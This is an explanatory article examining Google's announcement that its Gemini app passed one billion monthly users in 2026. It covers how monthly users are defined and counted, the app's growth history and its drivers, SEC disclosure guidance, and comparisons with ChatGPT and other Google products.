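# Google's Gemini app and its one billion monthly users

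## What Google announced and what the Gemini app is

On 11 August 2026, Google announced that more than one billion people use its Gemini app every month. The app is an AI assistant for consumers. A person types, speaks or shows it a picture, and it replies with text, speech, images or video, or carries out a task such as booking a ride. People can use it through apps for phones and computers or at gemini.google.com. Google opened it to the public as Bard in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini in February 2024.

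Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced the milestone in a post on X, calling the app "our fastest growing product ever, and our 14th to hit the 1B-user mark" (quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Google Gemini App Surpasses 1 Billion Monthly Active Users*, 2026). Google followed the same day with a list of usage figures on its blog, in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Josh Woodward, the vice president in charge of the app, wrote the list, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

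The number 14 follows from Google's count on 19 May, when Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that 13 Google products had more than a billion users each, five of them with more than three billion. Li (2026), in *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what’s next*, named seven of the 13: Search, Gmail, Android, Maps, Chrome, the Play app store and YouTube.

The "fastest growing" claim is harder to check because Google gave neither a starting date nor a measure of growth. The app took almost three years and five months to reach a billion monthly users if counted from the opening of Bard, or two and a half years if counted from the new name and the first phone app. Yet Pichai had said in May that AI Mode, which lets people put questions to an AI inside Google Search, had passed a billion monthly users "in just a year". Both claims can be true only if Google treats AI Mode as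 part of Search rather than as a separate product, and Pichai did present it as an upgrade to Search.

The milestone came at an awkward time for Google. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* reported that the company had reorganised its AI division a week earlier and had still not released its new flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had first promised for June. The newspaper judged Google's audience to be its main asset while rivals released models that many considered stronger. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had announced a billion weekly users on 6 August.

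### The figures in the blog post

Along with the count of one billion monthly users, Google published eight smaller figures about how people use the app, but no revenue figure. The eight figures do not all measure the same kind of thing.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 63% | Share of the app's users who talk to Gemini. Google adds that more people now use voice alone. |
| 43% more likely | "Busy parents", compared with a group that Google does not name, to use voice for everyday tasks |
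| One in five | Share of interactions in Gemini Live, the app's mode for spoken conversation in real time, in which people also use the camera or share their screen |
| 38% | Share of school-related requests that include an attachment |
| More than 150 million a day | Images that Gemini generates for all users together |
| More than 40 | Popular apps on Android phones in which Gemini can carry out actions, such as reserving a table |
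| More than 100 million | Active users on iOS, the operating system of Apple's iPhone |
| About twice as often | How frequently "power users" on Apple's Mac computers send requests, compared with use elsewhere |

Only the 63% and the iOS total, like the billion, describe how many people do something. Google did not say how often someone must speak to be included in the 63%, and its post does not give the period over which it counts an iOS user as active. Li assumed that the iOS figure was part of the monthly billion, which is the natural reading, and so arrived at "over a tenth" of all users.

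The figures for Gemini Live and schoolwork are percentages of interactions and requests, not users. A student who photographs twenty worksheets in an evening adds twenty requests with attachments, while a classmate who types one question adds one request without an attachment. The 38% could therefore come from a small group of heavy users or from a habit common among students, and the post doesn't give enough information to tell which.

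Google's figure of 150 million images a day covers everything Gemini generates, for anyone. Google mentioned it under the heading of small businesses, and iPhone in Canada then reported that small business owners and creators make that many images a day for marketing and design. The total averages about one image per monthly user per week, but it doesn't show how many people make images. The Mac figure was also misreported. PYMNTS wrote in *Google Reports Gemini App Is Its Fastest Product to 1 Billion Users* (2026) that Mac users in general send requests twice as often, whereas Google had limited the comparison to power users, people who use a product a lot.

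The figure for Android apps measures what the software can do, and Google did not say how many people have used Gemini to book a ride or reserve a table.

### From Bard to Gemini

In an explainer, Google calls the Gemini app "an interface to a multimodal LLM". An LLM, or large language model, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes an answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. "Multimodal" means that the model also handles other material, such as images and sound. The app is the part that people see, including the text box, the microphone button and the chat history.

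Google opened the first version of the app, called Bard, to people in the United States and the United Kingdom on 21 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), called it "an early experiment", and people had to sign up for access. Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, an earlier Google language model, and Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep the answers on topic. The post included one of Bard's errors, a wrong scientific name for a common houseplant. Hsiao and Collins described Bard as complementary to Google Search, and a button under its answers opened Search in a new tab so that people could check what they had read.

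In December 2023 Google introduced a new family of models called Gemini, and on 8 February 2024 it gave its chatbot, Bard, the same name. Hsiao (2024) explained in *Bard becomes Gemini* that Bard had always been meant to offer direct access to Google's models, and that the new name reflected the models now behind it. The renaming came with the first phone app, for Android. iPhone owners at first got Gemini inside the existing Google app.

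The Android app could also serve as the phone's assistant. Since 2016 Google had offered Google Assistant, a voice assistant that sets timers, makes calls and controls home devices. People who downloaded the Gemini app, or accepted an offer inside Google Assistant to switch, now got Gemini when they said "Hey Google" or used the phone's assistant shortcut. Hsiao called this an important first step towards "a true AI assistant". Gemini has been replacing Google Assistant ever since, and many of its users now encounter it as the assistant on their phone.

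By 2026 the product had also moved from answering questions towards acting for its users. At its developer conference in May, Google presented Daily Brief, which compiles a morning digest from a person's inbox, calendar and tasks. It also presented Gemini Spark, an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself, which works on longer jobs in the background. Google released Spark first to testers and to subscribers of its most expensive plan in the United States. In the total of one billion monthly users, someone who asks for one recipe a month counts the same as someone who runs Spark around the clock.

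The name "the Gemini app" can also cover more products than it suggests. Google's help pages describe versions for phones, the web, Macs and Windows computers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) applies to a longer list that includes Gemini in the Chrome browser, Google Maps, cars, headsets that run Android XR and, in some places, the Google Messages app. Google says in the notice that it sometimes calls this whole group "the Gemini app". The list defines where the privacy terms apply, and Google has not said whether it uses the same list to count users.

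### The app, the models and AI in Search

Since February 2024, Google has used the name Gemini for both a family of models and an app. The models are the trained systems that compute an answer. The app is one of many products that send requests to those models, and most of the others have their own users. For example, Ask Maps answers questions inside Google Maps, and Ask YouTube answers questions about videos, but using either one does not make someone a user of the Gemini app. Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that more than 140 million people used Ask YouTube on YouTube's video pages in June 2026.

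Other companies also build on the models. Pichai said that more than nine million developers do so each month, and that Google's models process about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute for customers who connect their own software to them. By the end of October that rate had risen to nearly 32 billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Google's presentations often show such numbers next to the app's user total, but they measure demand for the models from businesses and programmers, and can grow even if the app gains no users.

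Users of the app also don't necessarily use Google's best model. Google has withdrawn the stronger Flash and Pro models from free accounts, which since 9 October 2026 have had only Flash-Lite, a light and inexpensive model. Rijo reported that consumers can use Gemini 4 Argon, one of the new generation of models, only if they pay for one of the two higher plans. The claim that a billion people use the app each month is therefore much weaker than a claim that a billion people use the most capable AI Google sells.

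The Gemini app is also often confused with the AI features in Google Search. AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results. AI Mode lets people ask longer questions and follow up on the answers, much as they would in a chatbot. In May 2026, Pichai said that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than one billion. He reported the Gemini app separately, at more than 900 million. The app had fewer users than either search feature, so its total cannot have included all the users of either one.

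The three totals also can't be added together, because the same person may use AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app. By July Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience, but it still reported the app's users separately. News reports have not always distinguished the app from Google's other products. Hürriyet Daily News wrote that Google based the one billion figure on use of the app "across its ecosystem", and soon afterwards listed Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube as parts of that ecosystem. Readers could easily take this to mean that the figure includes everyone whose Gmail has an AI feature, which Google has not said.

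### Monthly, weekly and daily users

The one billion figure is the number of monthly active users (MAU), meaning the different people who use a product at least once in a month. Weekly active users (WAU) and daily active users (DAU) are the same count over a week and a day.

All three measures count a person once, however often they return, so occasional users affect them very differently. Suppose thirty people each open an app once in a thirty-day month, each on a different day. The app then has 30 monthly users, 7 weekly users and 1 daily user. If the same thirty people open it every day, all three numbers are 30. The monthly total is the same in both cases, although people open the app thirty times as often in the second.

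Google uses daily, weekly and monthly measures. In the July call Pichai gave a weekly total for Antigravity, a tool for programmers, and a growth rate for daily users who make videos in the Gemini app. He said the app as a whole had 950 million monthly users and that its daily users had tripled in a year. In May he had reported that daily requests to the app had grown more than sevenfold in a year. Both statements are good evidence that use has grown faster than the monthly count, which a little more than doubled in the year to May. But he gave no underlying figures for either, so nobody outside Google can convert these growth rates into a number of people or requests per day.

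### What Google left out

Google did not give a daily or weekly total in the August announcement either. Google did not define a monthly user, as SiliconANGLE pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell how little someone has to do to be counted.

Google's announcement included no financial information. Google sells several plans that give subscribers better models and higher limits, but it has not published how many people pay for them. The closest figure comes from Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) in April, when the company reported 350 million paid subscriptions of all kinds and named YouTube and the storage service Google One as the main drivers. It also said the quarter was the strongest so far for its consumer AI plans, mostly because of the Gemini app, but gave no number for those plans. The 350 million is therefore only a very loose upper limit on the number of people who pay for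 Gemini.

Alphabet repeated that the app had reached one billion users when it published its quarterly results on 28 October. Its slides for investors listed monthly active users as "1B+", which was no more exact than the figure it gave in August. Rijo found that the documents did not include the number of paying AI subscribers, the app's revenue or a daily user total.

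## How Google counts a monthly user

A company counts its monthly users from the activity records on its servers. It must first decide which action makes someone a user, which apps and devices count, and how long a "month" is. It also needs a way to estimate how many people its accounts and devices represent, and a way to remove automated traffic. Google has not published its full rule for any of these, though some of its other statements narrow the possibilities. Search Engine Journal found no explanation of the method or the period in either the blog post of 11 August or Woodward's thread on X, which gave the same figures.

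Google gives such details for some other figures. Pichai's July total for Ask YouTube specified an act, a place and a calendar month, but in the same remarks he gave no such details for the Gemini app's 950 million. Google also uses footnotes to limit its claims. When it announced in July that Gemini could carry out actions in more than 40 Android apps, it used a footnote to limit the claim to adults and to certain devices and markets, and to explain that the total combined apps supported in the United States and South Korea. The August post repeated the app total without the footnote, and it has no footnote for the user total either.

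### The act that counts

Google's post refers to people "using" the Gemini app, which could mean anyone who opens the app or loads gemini.google.com, or only those who ask it for something. The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users*, citing the technology site Ars Technica, says the total includes anyone who used Gemini "only once in the past month". That is true of any monthly count, and it doesn't explain what counts as using Gemini.

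The difference could matter a great deal for an app that comes with the phone. On many Android phones, holding the power button opens Gemini. Someone who was only trying to switch the phone off, and who closes Gemini without asking it anything, counts as a monthly user under the loose rule but not under the strict one.

Gemini can also start by accident, for example when a phone picks up a noise that sounds like "Hey Google". Google says in its privacy notice that if Gemini responds, it treats the input "like a normal activation". This describes how Google handles data, and Google has not said that it counts users in the same way. If it does, a single accidental activation in a month could add a user to the total.

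Setting a timer by voice is a simpler case. If Google includes the phone's assistant in the total, the request would count under either rule, because the person asks for something and Gemini does it. As Gemini takes over such requests from Google Assistant, someone who has never typed a question to a chatbot could become a monthly user of the Gemini app by setting a timer.

It isn't clear whether Google has always counted people who use spoken commands. In April 2025, when a court hearing revealed that Gemini had about 350 million monthly users, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot claims 350 million users* guessed that the figure covered only the chatbot app and left out voice input on Android. The article added that Google probably had an interest in looking small in the court case. If the guess was right and Google has since started to include spoken commands, part of the app's later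 growth came from a change in how Google counts users. Google has not published enough to confirm this or rule it out.

Some newer features also make it unclear who counts as a user. People can schedule tasks for Gemini to carry out by itself, so someone who set up a weekly task in June could generate activity throughout July without opening the app. People can also share a chat through a public link, and a friend who follows the link may read what Gemini wrote without ever asking it anything. Google says it collects data about these visits but doesn't say whether it counts the visitors as users.

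### "Monthly active users" and "monthly users"

Google changed its wording between July and August. In July, Pichai's remarks and the accompanying graphic gave the figure in "monthly active users", and 9to5Google quoted the same term from the earnings release. The 11 August blog post used "monthly users" instead, but kept "active users" for the iPhone figure in the same list. Search Engine Journal pointed out the change.

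An "active" user is usually just someone who did whatever the company chose to count, so dropping the word doesn't necessarily change the total. Google also appears to use the two terms loosely. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet gave "monthly users" for AI Overviews and "monthly active users" for the Gemini app in neighbouring paragraphs. Its October slides for investors used "monthly active users" again for the app's billion. Google most likely counted the same thing throughout and worded the August post less carefully.

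The October earnings release was even less specific, saying that the app "has reached one billion users" without giving a period, as Rijo reported. The Associated Press report *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) repeated the figure in that form. Without the word "monthly", a billion users could also mean everyone who has ever tried the app, a much easier total to reach.

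### The apps and devices that count

The Next Web wrote, without citing a Google source, that the total includes people who open the Gemini app or its web interface "and nothing else". That would exclude AI Mode in Search and Gemini in Gmail and Google Docs. In *How Google Got Its Groove Back and Edged Ahead of OpenAI*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he was never sure whether using Gemini in Docs or Gmail made someone a Gemini user. A reader then pointed him to an earnings release that gave the number for "the Gemini App". From this and a Google blog post, he presumed that the number covered the Android and iPhone apps and visits to gemini.google.com.

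Google reports separate totals for AI Overviews and AI Mode, which confirms part of this account, but it has published no similar figures for Gmail and Docs. It is reasonable to infer from the words "Gemini app" that Gmail and Docs are excluded, but that depends on what Google means by that term. The list of products in Google's privacy notice omits Gmail and Docs, but it includes much more than the app and website that The Next Web described.

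| Where someone uses Gemini | On Google's list? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Yes | gemini.google.com and browser sidebars |
| Android phones | Yes | Includes Gemini as the phone's default assistant |
| iPhones and Macs | Yes | Through Gemini's own apps |
| Watches | Yes, as devices paired with an Android phone | The owner may already count through the phone |
| Cars | Yes | Android Auto, which runs from a phone, and cars with Google built in |
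| Chrome | Yes | Gemini can read the page that the person has open |
| Televisions | Yes, if updated to the new Gemini experience | Several people may share one set |
| Google Messages | Yes, in some locations | |
| Home speakers | No | "Gemini for Home" has separate privacy settings |
| Gmail and Google Docs | No | People can still connect them to the Gemini app |

Google drew up the list for privacy purposes and last updated it on 26 October, more than two months after the announcement, so it isn't conclusive evidence of how Google counted monthly users in August.

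Adding watches and cars would probably change the total very little, because most of their owners also have a phone with Gemini on it. Chrome could matter more, because some people might use Gemini only by clicking its button in the browser, perhaps once a month to summarise a page. The number of such people is unknown.

Google has not published a full breakdown, but it almost certainly has the figures to answer these questions. It gave a separate user total for iPhones and compared how often people send requests on Macs and on "other surfaces", so it can separate at least some kinds of use.

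### The length of a month

A monthly count can cover a calendar month or a rolling window, usually the latest 28 or 30 days. A 28-day window has the advantage of always containing four of each weekday. A rolling window also gives a new total every day, so a company can announce a milestone as soon as it reaches it. Google announced its billion users on 11 August, which could fit either a rolling window or a July total that Google finished calculating in August.

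It is hard to say how fast the app was growing without exact dates. The Next Web wrote that Gemini had added 50 million users in a fortnight, but Pichai had given the figure of 950 million on 22 July, twenty days before the announcement. Although he said "now", he was presenting results for a quarter that ended on 30 June, so the figure could have been several weeks old. If it was for June, the app may have taken about six weeks to add the 50 million.

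The length of the window also affects the total directly, especially if many people use the app rarely. Suppose that someone has a 1 in 30 chance of using the app on any given day, regardless of what they did on other days. The chance that they don't use it on a given day is 29/30, and the chance that they don't use it for *n* days in a row is (29/30)^*n*. Their chance of entering a count that covers *n* days is therefore

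1 − (29/30)^*n*.

For thirty days this is about 64%, so about 1.57 billion such people would produce one billion monthly users. The table shows how many of them would be counted over periods of other lengths.

| Window | One person's chance of entering the count | Total from 1.57 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 52 million |
| 7 days | 21% | 331 million |
| 28 days | 61% | 960 million |
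| 30 days | 64% | 1 billion |
| 31 days | 65% | 1.02 billion |

An app with one billion monthly users could therefore have about 52 million users on a typical day. Counting over 31 days instead of 28 raises the monthly total by nearly 60 million, even if nobody's habits change. That is more than the difference between the figures Google gave in July and August. A company that counts by calendar month would see the same increase from February to March. People who use the app every day are counted in either case.

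About 36% of the billion people counted in one month would not be counted in the next, and a similar number of others would take their place.

Google's real users open the app more often, on average, than the people in the example. According to *Gemini usage is exploding* (2025), a slide shown at Google's antitrust trial gave 35 million daily and 350 million monthly users for March 2025, so the daily figure was 10% of the monthly one, compared with about 5% in the example. Even so, a large majority could be rare users. If 5% of monthly users opened the app every day and the other 95% behaved like the people in the example, the daily figure would be almost exactly 10% of the monthly one.

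### From accounts and devices to people

Google's headline in August referred to "people", but its servers record accounts, browsers and devices. Accounts are the easiest of these to count. Google says it keeps information about how often someone uses Gemini until that person deletes their Google Account, and that it uses Gemini data to measure how people use the service. It therefore has the records it needs to count every signed-in account that was active in a given month.

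One person can have several accounts, however. Someone who uses Gemini with both a personal account and a work account may count as two users unless Google links them. Google has not said whether it tries to link accounts, or whether the total includes work and school accounts.

People can also use Gemini without signing in. Google then processes data such as their IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection) and browser type, but says it does not associate this data with their Google Account. Google could therefore count someone twice if they use Gemini signed in on a phone and signed out on a library computer. Websites commonly recognise returning visitors by cookies, small files stored in the browser. If Google does this for signed-out users, it could count someone who deletes their cookies as a new person.

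Shared devices lower the count. A family of four may talk to Gemini on a television signed in to one parent's account and appear as a single user. Outsiders can't tell whether this effect is larger than that of people being counted twice. If one in ten people were counted twice and nobody shared an account, a billion recorded users would be about 909 million people.

Automated traffic is another source of error. A program can use a website much as a person would, and someone who controls thousands of fake accounts can make them look like thousands of users. False clicks on ads can cost advertisers money, and Alphabet says in its *Form 10-K*, its annual filing to US regulators, that its work against bad advertising includes "filtering out invalid traffic". Google says that it uses data to detect fraud and abuse on Gemini, but does not say whether it removes the accounts it catches from the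 user total. The growing use of AI agents makes it harder to decide what counts as a user, because an agent that opens Gemini in someone's browser may be acting for a real person who never looks at the page.

### What US securities guidance asks of companies

European Union law defines an active user in order to regulate large online services. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees companies that sell shares to the public, lets each company choose its own definition but generally expects the company to explain it. The SEC's guidance on this (Federal Register, 2020) includes daily and monthly active users among its examples.

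The guidance covers metrics in the "management's discussion and analysis", the part of a company's regular filings in which its managers explain the results. The SEC generally expects a company that uses a metric there to provide:

- a clear definition of the metric and of how the company calculates it;
- the reasons why it is useful to investors;
- an account of how management uses it to run or monitor the business.

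The company should also consider whether it needs to disclose estimates or assumptions behind the number to avoid misleading investors. If it changes its method, it should consider explaining what changed, why, and how the change affected the figures. In some cases it may also need to recalculate earlier figures. Such an explanation for the Gemini app would show whether Google started counting spoken commands on Android after 2025.

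The SEC wrote that its expectations depend on "the facts and circumstances". vLex's *SEC Issues Guidance On Disclosure Of Key Performance Indicators* explains that the guidance applies specifically to management's discussion and analysis, although companies may want to follow it elsewhere. It therefore doesn't directly cover a number that a company gives only in blog posts and on calls with investors.

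The SEC's staff can still ask about such a number. JD Supra reproduces an exchange between the staff and News Corp, a media company that had cited measures such as subscribers and unique users on its earnings calls. The staff asked News Corp to discuss these measures in its filings if it used them to manage the business, or to explain why it thought this unnecessary. News Corp agreed to add figures to its future filings.

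Alphabet does define some metrics in its annual filing, including paid clicks and cost per click. Paid clicks are clicks on ads in Google Search and on other Google properties such as Gmail, Maps and Play. Cost per click is the revenue from those clicks divided by their number. Alphabet says it periodically updates its counting methods, but it still reports these measures every quarter. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks rose 8% and cost per click rose 4% in the third quarter of 2026.

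Alphabet does not define a Gemini user alongside those metrics. Elsewhere in the filing it mentions 15 products with at least half a billion users each, but doesn't define "user" there. It has announced the Gemini total mainly through earnings releases, slides, Pichai's remarks and Google's blog, which also gives it more freedom over when to report the number. Rijo's table of quarterly figures lists "750m+" Gemini users for the fourth quarter of 2025 and 950 million for the second quarter of 2026, but has no total for the quarter in between.

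Whether Alphabet should define the metric in its filings depends largely on whether the number is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote or invest. Paid clicks help explain most of Google's advertising revenue. The number of Gemini users has no such direct link to revenue, and Google says it does not currently use people's Gemini chats to show them ads. But Pichai put the billion users next to the company's revenue growth in his statement on the October results, which suggests he expected investors to care about the number. The SEC's staff could reasonably ask Alphabet the same question they asked News Corp.

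## Growth from 90 million to one billion users, and what drove it

According to Google, the Gemini app grew from 90 million monthly users in October 2024 to more than a billion in August 2026, an elevenfold rise in 22 months. Google's totals are comparable only if it defined a user the same way throughout.

### The published totals

The two earliest figures, for October 2024 and March 2025, became public through an antitrust case. The US Justice Department wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance in search into AI, and Google showed the court user numbers that put it well behind OpenAI and Meta. Schoon reported both figures in *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing*.

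Google announced the later totals itself, mostly on investor calls and at I/O, its annual developer conference. Android Authority's *Google's strategy to grow Gemini seems to be working* (2025) includes the July 2025 figure. Pichai (2025) gave the next total in October, and he gave another in February 2026 on the *Q4 earnings call*.

| Date | Monthly users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 90 million | Court hearing, reported by Schoon |
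| March 2025 | 350 million | The same hearing, reported by Schoon |
| May 2025 | Over 400 million | I/O 2025, recalled by Pichai a year later |
| July 2025 | Over 450 million | Results call, reported by Android Authority |
| 29 October 2025 | Over 650 million | Results call, Pichai |
| February 2026 | Over 750 million | Results call, Pichai |
| 19 May 2026 | Over 900 million | I/O 2026, Pichai |
| 22 July 2026 | 950 million | Results call, Pichai |
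| 11 August 2026 | Over 1 billion | Blog post, Google |
| 28 October 2026 | "1B+" | Slides for investors, reported by Rijo |

SiliconANGLE wrongly dated the 900 million announcement to June. That leaves one month instead of two before the next figure, which makes growth look about twice as fast as it was.

News reports of these totals don't confirm them independently. Willison, for example, quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article that put the app at 450 million users in July 2025 and 650 million in October, but the second number came from Alphabet's own earnings report. The measurement company Comscore provides some outside evidence. According to Rijo, it found that Gemini's share of the prompts Americans send to seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June. This supports the view that use of Gemini was growing quickly, but it covers only one country and counts prompts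 rather than users, and Comscore did not publish the size of its panels.

### How fast the app grew

The average monthly growth rate between two totals is

(later total ÷ earlier total)^(1 ÷ number of months) − 1.

The reported number of monthly users rose from 400 million in May 2025 to 900 million in May 2026. That is a factor of 2.25, or about 7% growth a month, and at that rate the number of users doubles in about ten months.

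| Period | Reported totals | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 90 million to 350 million | 31% |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | 90 million to 650 million | 18% |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | 400 million to 900 million | 7% |
| October 2025 to October 2026 | 650 million to 1 billion | 3.7% |

These rates are approximate because Google gave nearly all its public totals as minimums, with "over" or a plus sign. "Over 650 million" could mean 651 million or 699 million. Every total Google announced was also a multiple of 50 million, which suggests that it either waits until it reaches a round number or rounds down to one.

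If Google always rounded down to a multiple of 50 million, the app grew by between 5.9% and 7.5% a month from May 2025 to May 2026. Growth from 650 million users in October 2025 to one billion in October 2026 works out at 3.7% a month, but both figures are minimums. Growth could have been as low as 3% a month if the app had almost 700 million users in October 2025, or higher than 3.7% if it had many more than a billion by October 2026.

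Because the reported totals are floors, growth can appear to speed up or slow down over short periods when it hasn't. The reported total rose by 50 million in the roughly nine weeks from 19 May to 22 July 2026, then by another 50 million in less than three weeks. Gizmodo's *Google Gemini Just Hit One Billion Monthly Users in Record Speed* (2026) took the August figure as a sign that growth was accelerating.

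Steady growth would fit the same announcements. An app that had 904 million users on 19 May and gained 8 million a week would have had 952 million on 30 June, the date Pichai's July figure may refer to, and one billion on 11 August. The announcements would also fit an app that stayed just under 950 million until late June and then grew very quickly.

A slowdown after August is just as uncertain. Rijo calculated that the app gained about 50 million users between the July and October results, or 5% in three months. This calculation treats the "1B+" on Google's slide as an exact total. If the app had kept gaining 8 million users a week after 11 August, it would have had about 1.09 billion by 28 October, and "1B+" would still have been correct.

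The floors matter much less over longer periods. The total grew more than sevenfold in the year to October 2025. Matching that would have required about 4.7 billion users by October 2026, so percentage growth certainly slowed. It is less clear whether the app also gained fewer people. It added about 560 million users in the first year and at least 300 million in the second. The two gains would be roughly equal if the true total in October 2026 was about 1.2 billion.

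### Is Gemini Google's fastest-growing product?

Google repeated its "fastest-growing" claim with the October results, Huamani reported, but has never explained how it measures growth. The obvious measure is the time a product takes to reach a billion monthly users, since Pichai made the claim in the same sentence as that milestone.

Several other Google products have also reached a billion users. *Google Photos has over 1 billion users* (Schoon, 2019) gives the dates for Photos, which stores people's pictures, and for Gmail. The web browser Chrome came out in 2008 and reached a billion monthly users in April 2016, according to *Tech Companies Chase the Ultimate Milestone* (VanderMey, 2016). Google announced the billion-user figure for AI Overviews in *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world* (Venkatachary, 2024).

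| Product | Start | A billion monthly users | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 2004 | 2016 | About 12 years |
| Chrome | 2008 | April 2016 | About 7½ years |
| Google Photos | Mid-2015 | Summer 2019 | About 4 years |
| Gemini app, counted from Bard | March 2023 | August 2026 | 41 months |
| Gemini app, counted from the new name | February 2024 | August 2026 | 30 months |
| AI Mode | 2025 | By May 2026 | About a year |
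| AI Overviews | May 2024 | Around October 2024 | About 5 months |

Even counting from Bard's launch, Gemini reached a billion users more than half a year faster than Photos. The comparison is fair in an important respect, because Photos also came preinstalled on Android phones, as TechSpot's *Google Photos passes the one billion user mark* noted. The table covers only three of the 13 Google products that had reached a billion users before Gemini. Two others, Google Maps and YouTube, also appear to have been slower than Gemini. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion Users Faster Than Any App in History* reports an estimate by Sensor Tower, a company that measures app use, that their phone apps took between five and eight years, as did those for Chrome, Messenger and TikTok.

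AI Overviews and AI Mode reached a billion users much faster than Gemini, but Google seems to treat them as features of Search. Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each* (2026) lists neither, although both had passed a billion by then. It does list Discover, a feed of articles that people mostly see inside the Google app, and Lens, which searches with a phone's camera and which many people also use through that app. It isn't obvious why those two count as products while AI Mode is a feature. Google's claim is therefore plausible if it covers only what the company calls products, but false if it also covers features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode.

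AI Overviews also shows that fast growth may be weak evidence of demand. Google placed the summaries in front of people who were already searching, so they did not have to look for a new product or decide to try it. The figure of a billion came with an expansion to more countries.

Gizmodo claimed more broadly that Gemini had beaten ChatGPT's record as the fastest app from any company to reach a billion monthly users. It dated the standalone app's launch to November 2024, which would mean Gemini took 21 months. That date can't be right for the app as a whole, because Google released the Android version in February 2024 and its court figures show 90 million monthly users by that October.

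Which app holds the record also depends on the starting date. Reuters' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026) reported Sensor Tower's estimate that the ChatGPT app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, about three years after its launch. Quartz (2026) counted from ChatGPT's opening in November 2022, which made it just under three and a half years. Gemini was about six months faster than ChatGPT if both are measured from their first phone apps, but the two took almost exactly the same time from the first public version of each chatbot. Neither comparison settles who holds the record, because Sensor Tower's estimate is for app users, whereas Google's total also covers the web.

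### What makes a monthly total grow

A monthly total changes when people use the app for the first time, come back after a month or more away, or stop using it. Google has published a few counts of new users after particular launches, but never the number who returned or left. A launch that brings in 20 million people adds 20 million to the total only if they are still using the app when Google next counts and nobody else has left.

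The total can also rise without any newcomers, if existing users open the app more often. Consider again someone who has a 1 in 30 chance of using Gemini on any given day, and therefore a 64% chance of entering a thirty-day count. If a better model or a useful new feature raises the daily chance to 1 in 15, the chance of entering the count becomes

1 − (14/15)^30 ≈ 87%.

Among 1.57 billion such people, the number of monthly users would rise from one billion to 1.37 billion, even though nobody new had tried the app.

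Gemini's monthly users almost quadrupled between October 2024 and March 2025, the app's fastest percentage growth. It gained 260 million users, about a quarter of the eventual billion, before any of the launches that journalists usually credit. The image tool Nano Banana came five months later. Google was already replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on Android phones, and by July 2025 Gemini was the default assistant on most new ones, according to Android Authority. The publication also suggested that new features, such as song identification and an interactive notepad called Canvas, contributed to the growth.

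### Nano Banana

Of the app's launches, Nano Banana has the best evidence of bringing in new users. Google added this image editor in late August 2025. It edits photos from written requests, and people can use it to change a picture's style, combine several photos or make a portrait look like a plastic figurine.

About a week after the release, Woodward said that more than 10 million of the tool's users were new to the Gemini app and that people had edited over 200 million images, according to 9to5Google (2025). By 9 September the app had added 23 million users, according to Storyboard18's *Nano Banana effect* (2025). Both counts of new users are much smaller than the rise in monthly users, from over 450 million in July to over 650 million at the end of October.

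Between March and July 2025, the app gained about 25 million users a month. At that pace it would have gained some 80 million more by the end of October and reached about 530 million. The reported total was about 120 million higher, which is a rough estimate of how much of that rise was unusual. Rounding in the figures could move this estimate by tens of millions in either direction.

Nano Banana could account for most of the extra 120 million. At the early rate of 23 million new users a fortnight, the app would have gained about 105 million by the October announcement. But this assumes that the rate stayed constant, that the new users kept using the app, and that none of them would have come without Nano Banana. Storyboard18's figure of 23 million seems to include all new users of the app, even those who never used the image tool.

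Other evidence also suggests that Nano Banana brought in many users. The app reached first place in Apple's App Store in mid-September, and Google spoke of "tens of millions" of new users in a few weeks, according to Tom's Guide's *Gemini is now #1 in the App Store*. iPhone users had to choose to download Gemini because it is not the phone's built-in assistant, so Nano Banana's popularity must have come at least partly from the tool itself.

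Woodward has also said that many newcomers later used the app for other tasks. In an interview for Business Insider's *Google Gemini exec says Nano Banana made its app a hit*, he described "huge growth" among people aged 18 to 34 and a shift towards more female users. He traced the figurine trend to an influencer in Thailand and said it spread from there to Vietnam and Indonesia. Woodward is a Google executive and gave no numbers for these claims, but they explain how a picture-editing tool could have a lasting effect on the app's user total.

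People also used the app more. Pichai told investors that queries had tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025. Monthly users rose by about 44% over roughly the same period, so queries per user about doubled. Image editing probably contributed, since one person may ask for several versions of a picture, but Pichai did not break the queries down by type.

### Gemini 3 and the free plans

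Google released Gemini 3, a new generation of its models, in November 2025. Pichai said in February that the launch was in December, but Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI* puts it in mid-November. Gizmodo wrote that the model had "wowed users" and raised doubts about how secure ChatGPT's lead was.

The user totals give little evidence that Gemini 3 set off a rush of new users. The app grew from over 650 million users at the end of October to over 750 million in February, a smaller rise than between July and October, which was a period of about the same length. These totals are minimums, but if Google rounded down to multiples of 50 million, the earlier rise was more than 150 million and the later one was less than that.

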